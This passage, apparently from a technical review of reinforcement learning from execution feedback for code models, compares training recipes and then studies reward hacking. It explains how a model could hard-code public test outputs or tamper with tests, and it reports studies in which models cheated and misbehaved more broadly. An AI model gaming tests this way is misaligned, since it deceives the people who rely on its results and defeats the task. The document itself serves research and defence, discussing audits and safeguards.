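A different team, Li, Chen and Tang (2026), got a smaller gain from a reduced version of MURPHY in *LEAP*. They trained models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Compiling and running these is slow, so they allowed only one revision per failed program. This version solved 77.2% of problems within three turns, compared with 75.2% for single-turn GRPO. The gain may have been smaller because they removed most of the branches.

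### What Meta's code team did next

Gehring and other members of Meta's code team soon changed much of the RLEF recipe. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen team, 2025) describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta released in September 2025. The team trained it with a variant of GRPO that used eight attempts per problem and no value function. They subtracted the group's average reward from each attempt's reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, because dividing gives some problems extra weight according to their difficulty.

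The CWM team also removed the KL penalty, which RLEF had kept partly to preserve variety in the model's responses. Instead, they raised PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.25 and left the lower one at 0.8. This lets a promising but unlikely token gain probability a little faster, and the team found that it preserved enough variety.

The competitive programming environment could still run the RLEF loop, with execution feedback after each failed attempt. But in the final joint training, the team allowed only one attempt per problem, with up to 64,000 tokens to leave room for long reasoning. The model can draft, check and rewrite a program in that attempt, but it can't see the results of running it.

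Code World Model kept execution feedback in a separate set of tasks, where it solved competition problems with access to a command line and was instructed to write and run its own tests before answering. In the first stage of joint training, competition problems made up 40% of the tasks, and half of them used this format. An RLEF model receives a fixed report after each failure, whereas Code World Model chooses what to run and when. The final reward still came from tests that the system ran on the submitted program.

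### Real, predicted and no feedback

In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) returned to the RLEF loop with Code World Model and asked whether the model could predict test results itself instead of having a computer run the tests. In their method, Self-RLEF, the model writes a program and then predicts its output on each public test. A separate prompt for the prediction hides the correct output so that the model cannot copy it. A third prompt shows the expected and predicted outputs side by side, and the model either submits the program or fixes it.

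The researchers trained the model with real feedback and replaced it with predictions only during evaluation. They allowed one repair in training and up to nine in evaluation. The table shows how often one complete attempt succeeded on the 282 CodeContests validation and test problems, which Gehring and colleagues also used.

| Training | Programs allowed | Feedback | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released Code World Model | 1 | None | 49.0 |
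| Single-turn, on competition problems | 1 | None | 60.8 |
| Multi-turn, plus output prediction | 3 | Predicted | 61.5 |
| Multi-turn, plus output prediction | 3 | Real | 62.7 |
| Multi-turn, plus output prediction | 10 | Predicted | 63.2 |
| Multi-turn, plus output prediction | 10 | Real | 65.3 |

The 70B model trained with RLEF averaged about 39% on these problems with up to three responses. A model less than half its size now solves far more with one response, after long reasoning. But the two models differ in so many other ways that we can learn little about the training methods from this comparison.

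The rise from 60.8% to 65.3% is not due to execution feedback alone, because the multi-turn model could also write up to ten programs instead of one, and a quarter of its training tasks were about predicting outputs. With a limit of three programs, its lead shrinks to 1.9 points. Comparing real with predicted feedback isolates the effect of feedback better, because the trained model and the turn limit are the same. Real feedback raised the score by 2.1 points with up to ten programs and by 1.2 with up to three. These gains are over the model's own fairly good guesses, not over having no feedback.

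With predicted feedback, repair raised the model's share of correct programs from 57.8% on the first try to 63.2%. It fixed a wrong program in 10.4% of attempts and broke a correct one in 5.0%. The same prompts lowered the released model's score by 4.8 points and that of Qwen3 32B, another open model, by 10.6. Repair again did not help models that had not been trained for it, as Olausson and colleagues had found with older models.

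Maimon and colleagues found that Self-RLEF, with up to ten programs, still did worse than having a model write ten independent programs and pick the one it predicted would pass the most public tests. They suspect that Self-RLEF keeps patching one idea instead of exploring others. Self-RLEF also stopped after 3.33 turns on average, so the two methods did not use the same amount of compute.

### Credit for early and late success

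RLEF gives a correct third response the same reward as a correct first one. Li, Chen and Tang argue that this kind of reward makes first attempts worse, because the model can rely on fixing them later.

This could happen because the better a model is at repair, the less it gains from getting the program right first time. If p is the chance that the first program is correct and q is the chance that the model repairs a wrong one, the chance of success is p + (1 − p)q. Raising p by ten percentage points therefore raises overall success by 10 × (1 − q) points, which is eight points if q is 0.2 but two if q is 0.8.

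The evidence that this happens in practice is mixed. RLEF's 8B model got worse at single-turn generation on the CodeContests test set but improved on the validation set. Maimon and colleagues' multi-turn model wrote a correct first program less often than the single-turn model (57.8% against 60.8%), but the two models were also trained on different tasks. MURPHY's maximum rule also gives late success full credit, yet first-attempt scores were higher than the untrained model's in all six combinations of model and test set.

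Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MusaCoder*, wrote the preference for early success into the reward. Like Li, Chen and Tang, they work at the chip company Moore Threads and train models to write GPU kernels. They want good first attempts because every extra turn means another round of compiling and testing. Their reward for a rollout is

R = α · (first score) + (1 − α) · (best score in any turn) + bonus for early success

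Suppose α is 0.7, a correct program scores 1 and a failed one scores −1. Ignoring the bonus, a rollout receives 1 if it succeeds immediately, −0.4 if it succeeds later and −1 if it never succeeds. Cheng and colleagues also apply the resulting advantage mainly to the tokens of the first response. The later turns therefore mostly help identify which first attempts were worth making, and they give the model little direct practice at repair. To compensate, a separate procedure turns some of the problems on which every attempt failed into repair exercises.

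Li, Chen and Tang rank rollouts of the same problem, so they don't have to choose a number like α. A first-turn success ranks above a second-turn success, and any success ranks above a failure. A rollout's reward is the number of rollouts ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, divided by the number of other rollouts. If five of eight rollouts of an easy problem succeed on the first turn, two on the second and one never, each second-turn success earns (1 − 5)/7, or −0.57. On a hard problem with one first-turn success, two second-turn successes and five failures, each second-turn success earns +0.57. A second-turn success therefore earns a negative reward only when first-turn successes outnumber failures.

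They also divided credit among the turns differently. In a rollout with a positive advantage, the last response gets the full amount and earlier responses get less. This would reduce the oddity in RLEF's calculation where a useless first response can receive the largest advantage in a successful rollout.

The ranking did not improve first attempts overall in the paper's own comparison. Ordinary multi-turn GRPO and the ranked version both solved 70.0% of the kernel problems on the first turn, while single-turn GRPO solved 66.0%. After three turns, the ranked version solved 80.8% and ordinary multi-turn GRPO solved 79.2%. The new reward therefore seems to have helped a little with repair, but ordinary multi-turn training did not produce the weak first attempts that the reward was meant to prevent.

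## Evidence that models exploit tests, and its lessons for reward design

A model trained on test results learns to do whatever passes the tests. Usually that means writing correct programs, but a model can also earn the reward while defeating the task's purpose, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The simplest way is to hard-code the answers, and RLEF's feedback contains all the information this would require.

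### Hard-coding the expected output

In the remainder problem described earlier, the feedback after the first failure gave the correct output for the public test: 0, 1, 12 and 499,999,999. A program that ignored its input and printed those four numbers would pass that test. If the public tests alone set the reward, it would receive the same +1 as a real solution. But RLEF also runs the program on private tests with different inputs, where it would fail, and the rollout would end with −1. The model would also lose any remaining turns, because passing the public tests ends the rollout.

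The model could still exploit the tests if the feedback omitted the expected outputs, because the problem statement for this task includes the same example with its outputs.

An honest failure also earns −1, however. A model that cannot solve a problem therefore loses nothing by hard-coding on its last turn, and it gains if the private tests sometimes fail to catch it. If they missed it one time in twenty, hard-coding would earn 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.9 on average, slightly better than the −1 for an honest failure.

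The split between public and private tests is only as reliable as the private tests, which may be too weak to catch wrong programs or may contain mistakes that reject correct ones. An agent that can edit files may also be able to tamper with the tests, and hiding the expected outputs won't prevent this. Tampering is hardly a problem in RLEF, because the model only submits a program and the system runs it in a sandbox.

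Gehring and colleagues do not report checking accepted programs for hard-coding, so we don't know how often it happened. Hard-coding is unlikely to explain much of RLEF's gain, because scores on the 165 test problems also depended on private tests.

### Feedback from private tests

In an appendix, Gehring and colleagues report relaxing the split between public and private tests after training. They ran each program on 20 of the available tests, including private ones, and showed the model up to eight failures. The table gives 1@3 solve rates.

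| Model | Problems | Feedback from public tests | Feedback from private tests too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B with RLEF | Validation | 17.2 | 18.1 |
| 8B with RLEF | Test | 16.0 | 14.4 |
| 70B with RLEF | Validation | 37.5 | 40.4 |
| 70B with RLEF | Test | 38.0 | 41.2 |

The authors take this as evidence that more feedback can help, but the changes are small. The 70B model's gain of 3.2 points on the test set is about five problems, and the 8B model's loss is about three. Compared with the 40.1% in the paper's main table, the 70B model's gain would be only 1.1 points, or about two problems.

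A bigger difficulty is that the models saw some of the tests used to score them. A model could have fixed the cause of a reported failure or added an exception for that one input, and the solve rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Hard-coding every answer would rarely have worked, since most problems also have many generated tests. But one or two exceptions might have been enough to make a nearly correct program pass.

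The experiment also let models try again after a program passed the public tests but failed a private one, which might raise their scores without any copying. Using separate groups of private tests for feedback and scoring would have ruled out copying.

### Wrong programs that pass, and correct ones that fail

A *false positive* is a wrong program that passes every test. Li and colleagues estimated that 62% of the programs that passed their original CodeContests tests were false positives. They reduced the rate to 4% by altering existing inputs to generate more tests and filtering out problems whose tests were still inadequate. They filtered only the validation and test problems, so the tests for the training problems, which determine RLEF's reward, may well be weaker.

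Li and colleagues also describe "slow positives", correct programs that are too inefficient for the problem's limits but pass because no test is large enough to expose them. The accepted program with three nested loops in the RLEF paper looks like one. If small tests often let slow programs through, training would have rewarded those programs, which might help explain why RLEF made first programs more likely to run out of time. The RLEF experiments don't test this explanation.

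Later audits were less favourable to CodeContests. *CodeContests+* (2025), which wrote new tests for the dataset, measures the share of correct programs that the tests accept and the share of wrong programs that they reject. *CodeHacker* (2026) used the same measures on 2,000 randomly chosen problems. After the researchers removed the invalid CodeContests tests, the approximately 29% whose inputs broke the problem's own rules, the remaining tests rejected just over three quarters of the wrong programs.

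These results are compatible with DeepMind's 4% because the two measure different things. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 20 of them correct, and the tests accept all the correct ones and a quarter of the wrong ones. The tests then accept 40 programs, and half of those are wrong. If 90 were correct, only two or three of the roughly 92 accepted programs would be wrong. Passing the same tests is much weaker evidence that a program is correct when the model is weak or the problems are hard, which is often the case early in training. *CodeHacker* concentrated on C++ programs, so the rates for RLEF's Python programs could differ.

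Tests can also reject correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, ran the correct Python solutions supplied with CodeContests against the dataset's own tests. Of the 122 test-set problems that had such solutions, 35 had at least one solution that failed. Some of these problems allow several valid answers but have tests that accept only one, and others have invalid test inputs on which correct programs produce different outputs.

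In RLEF, a mistaken private test changes a correct program's reward from +1 to −1. A mistaken public test could do more harm, since the model would be told that its correct answer was wrong and shown the output that would pass. Copying that output would be the easiest way to get past the test.

These audits are the evidence on test exploitation most directly relevant to RLEF, because they concern the dataset that supplied its rewards. They measure how many wrong programs can pass the tests, not whether training teaches a model to write more of them. *CodeContests+* comes closer to addressing that question by training models with reinforcement learning on the old and new tests. The more accurate tests gave better results.

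### Training on tasks that reward cheating

Researchers have deliberately trained models on tasks with exploitable tests to see what happens when cheating is rewarded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage code. When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

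The study tested what could happen and did not measure how often it does. The researchers chose the tasks and supplied the knowledge of how to exploit them, so the results cannot show how soon an ordinary model would discover the same exploits.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, asked whether teaching a model good principles first would protect it when later training rewarded cheating. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained this model and the original on coding tasks where cheating earned reward.

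To measure cheating, they used tasks from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). Its tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass only by cheating, for example by treating the tested inputs as special cases. The original model's cheating rate on the benchmark's competition-style problems rose from 3% to 38% after training. The models with a constitution also learned to cheat, with or without tools for acting on their environment. Mixing questions about the constitution into about a quarter of the training did not reduce cheating on these tasks.

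On single-turn text tasks, which were unlike the coding tasks used in training, the models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training. Unlike the Anthropic study, Khursheed and colleagues found almost no severe misbehaviour beyond the cheating. Whether reward hacking spreads into other misconduct seems to depend on the model and the training.

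The experiments used one 20-billion-parameter model, and every coding task in training was exploitable. A dataset with a few weak tests would reward cheating far less often. RLEF also gives the model far fewer ways to cheat than an environment with files and commands. But the results without tools suggest that the risk doesn't depend entirely on access to the tests. If a shortcut regularly earns more reward than an honest attempt, reinforcement learning can make the shortcut common, even in a model that has learned a rule against it.

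### Cheating by released models

*ImpossibleBench* was designed for models that companies had already released. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini found that leading models cheated frequently and that stronger models generally cheated more, which is worrying for anyone hoping that better models will solve the task instead. However, honest solutions always fail on this benchmark, so its rates don't estimate how often models cheat on ordinary work.

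RLEF hides its private tests from the model, so the model can't tailor a program to them as it can in *ImpossibleBench*. The mistaken public tests in CodeContests are closer to *ImpossibleBench*, because a correct program fails them and the feedback includes the answer that would pass.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks that models could solve honestly. Each model had to find hidden text without leaving the permitted area or breaking the rules, and nobody told the models to cheat. A monitoring model read the full record of each attempt and flagged prohibited shortcuts. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the cheating rates over 475 runs per model included 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. These are no longer the companies'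 newest models. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

Those results apply to agents that can explore a computer system, and they provide little evidence about a model that can only submit a program. The same limit applies to much of what *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports from work with Alibaba's Qwen models. Stronger models in that work still got around the checks, including by finding existing solutions and tampering with tests. This behaviour matters for successors to RLEF such as Code World Model, which can run commands while it works.

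### Can a good test suite be fooled?

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, lists "no reward hacking" among the advantages of execution feedback. Roitman argues that an agent can pass well-written tests only by solving the problem, and that test results contain no noise because the same code always receives the same reward.

Much of this is true. A reward model trained on human preferences can give high scores to a persuasive answer that is wrong, while persuasiveness doesn't help a program pass a test. Hidden tests also make simple hard-coding nearly useless. But the argument depends on well-written tests, and the audits of CodeContests show that these are hard to get, even for a well-known dataset whose creators worked to improve its tests.

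A test can be consistent without being accurate. If a faulty test accepts a wrong program every time, training will reinforce that program every time, whereas random errors would at least partly cancel out. Test results in RLEF also aren't perfectly repeatable, because the usual 10-second limit is measured in real time and a program that runs close to the limit might pass on one run and fail on another.

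The guide's account of "RLEF" also describes a different method from the one Gehring and colleagues developed. It cites CodeRL, the 2022 method mentioned earlier, and the guide's bibliography doesn't include the RLEF paper. The account defines the reward as the share of tests passed, although a summary table in the same chapter lists it as binary. RLEF gives +1 only if every test passes, and this difference affects how much reward a model can get from hard-coding.

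### All-or-nothing and partial credit

In this example, a problem has ten tests, three of them public. A model can hard-code the three public answers or make an honest attempt that has a 20% chance of passing all ten tests and otherwise passes only one public test. The table shows the average reward for each choice and the reward for an honest program that fails just one private test.

| Program | RLEF's rule | Share of all ten tests | Share of seven private tests |
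|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | −1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Honest attempt, on average | −0.6 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Honest program that fails one private test | −1 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Under RLEF's rule, the honest attempt has a clearly higher expected reward than hard-coding. If the reward is the share of all tests passed, hard-coding does slightly better, because three easy passes are worth more than a small chance of passing ten. If the reward is the share of private tests passed, the honest attempt does better again, and a program that is nearly right still gets some credit.

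RLEF's reward doesn't reflect how close that last program came to passing, which is the main argument for partial credit. *SWE-RM* (2025), a study of agents that fix bugs in software projects, raises a similar objection to pass-or-fail rewards, which can't distinguish a good attempt from a poor one when both pass or both fail. It instead trains a model to score attempts without running the code. These scores make finer distinctions, but the model in training can exploit a learned judge too. *The Verification Horizon* warns that such judges become vulnerable as that model gets stronger.

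Partial credit on private tests can also reward a program that solves nothing. If many of a problem's answers are "yes", a program that always prints "yes" will pass many of the tests. An all-or-nothing rule rewards that program only if every answer is "yes".

*CWM* describes a compromise that Meta's code team used for Code World Model's software engineering tasks. An attempt scores 1 if it passes all the hidden tests. A failed attempt scores 0 if its changes to the code are similar enough to the known correct fix, and −1 otherwise. The team found that this helped the model locate bugs and learn from problems it couldn't yet solve. An attempt that special-cases a few tests but fails others still scores −1 unless its changes resemble the real fix. The drawback is that a failed attempt at a valid but unusual fix gets no partial credit. For competition problems, the team kept an all-or-nothing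 reward of +1 or −1.

### Protecting the reward

The evidence supports hiding the tests that set the reward, but hiding them isn't enough if they are weak. Improving the tests before training is probably the most useful step for a method like RLEF, because its model has few other ways to cheat. New tests should include large inputs that expose slow programs, and problems with several valid answers need a checker that accepts all of them.

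Temporarily revealing hidden tests can help a model start learning from tasks it can't yet solve. Code World Model initially solved none of its 5,700 hardest software engineering tasks, so it had no successes to learn from. Its developers added the hidden test to the prompt as a hint, which raised the success rate to about 30%, and removed the hints later in training. Some of the successes with hints may have come from writing code to suit the test, so the success rate without hints is more reliable.

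If an agent can edit files, the final tests also have to be kept where it can't reach them. On competition problems, Code World Model's final tests ran on remote machines, so changing a local copy would not have affected the reward. Protecting the test files isn't enough if the agent has internet access, because it might still find a published solution.

Developers can check for remaining problems by running a sample of accepted programs on new tests not used in training. If the pass rate rises on the original tests but not on the new ones, the model is probably learning to exploit the tests. Reading the programs also helps, since hard-coded answers are often obvious, but automated readers miss some cases. Khursheed and colleagues had three Claude models look for cheating, each set to falsely flag 2% of honest attempts. They caught most cheating on competition-style problems. On larger software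 tasks, they caught less of the cheating by the models with a constitution, which seemed to cheat on tasks where it was harder to spot.

A reward for the final program also reinforces everything the model wrote on the way to it, so the whole attempt is worth checking. During Code World Model's training, some attempts contained gibberish but still passed the tests, and rewarding them made gibberish more common. The team stopped the increase by rejecting any attempt that contained a rare token that the model had given a probability below about one in a million.
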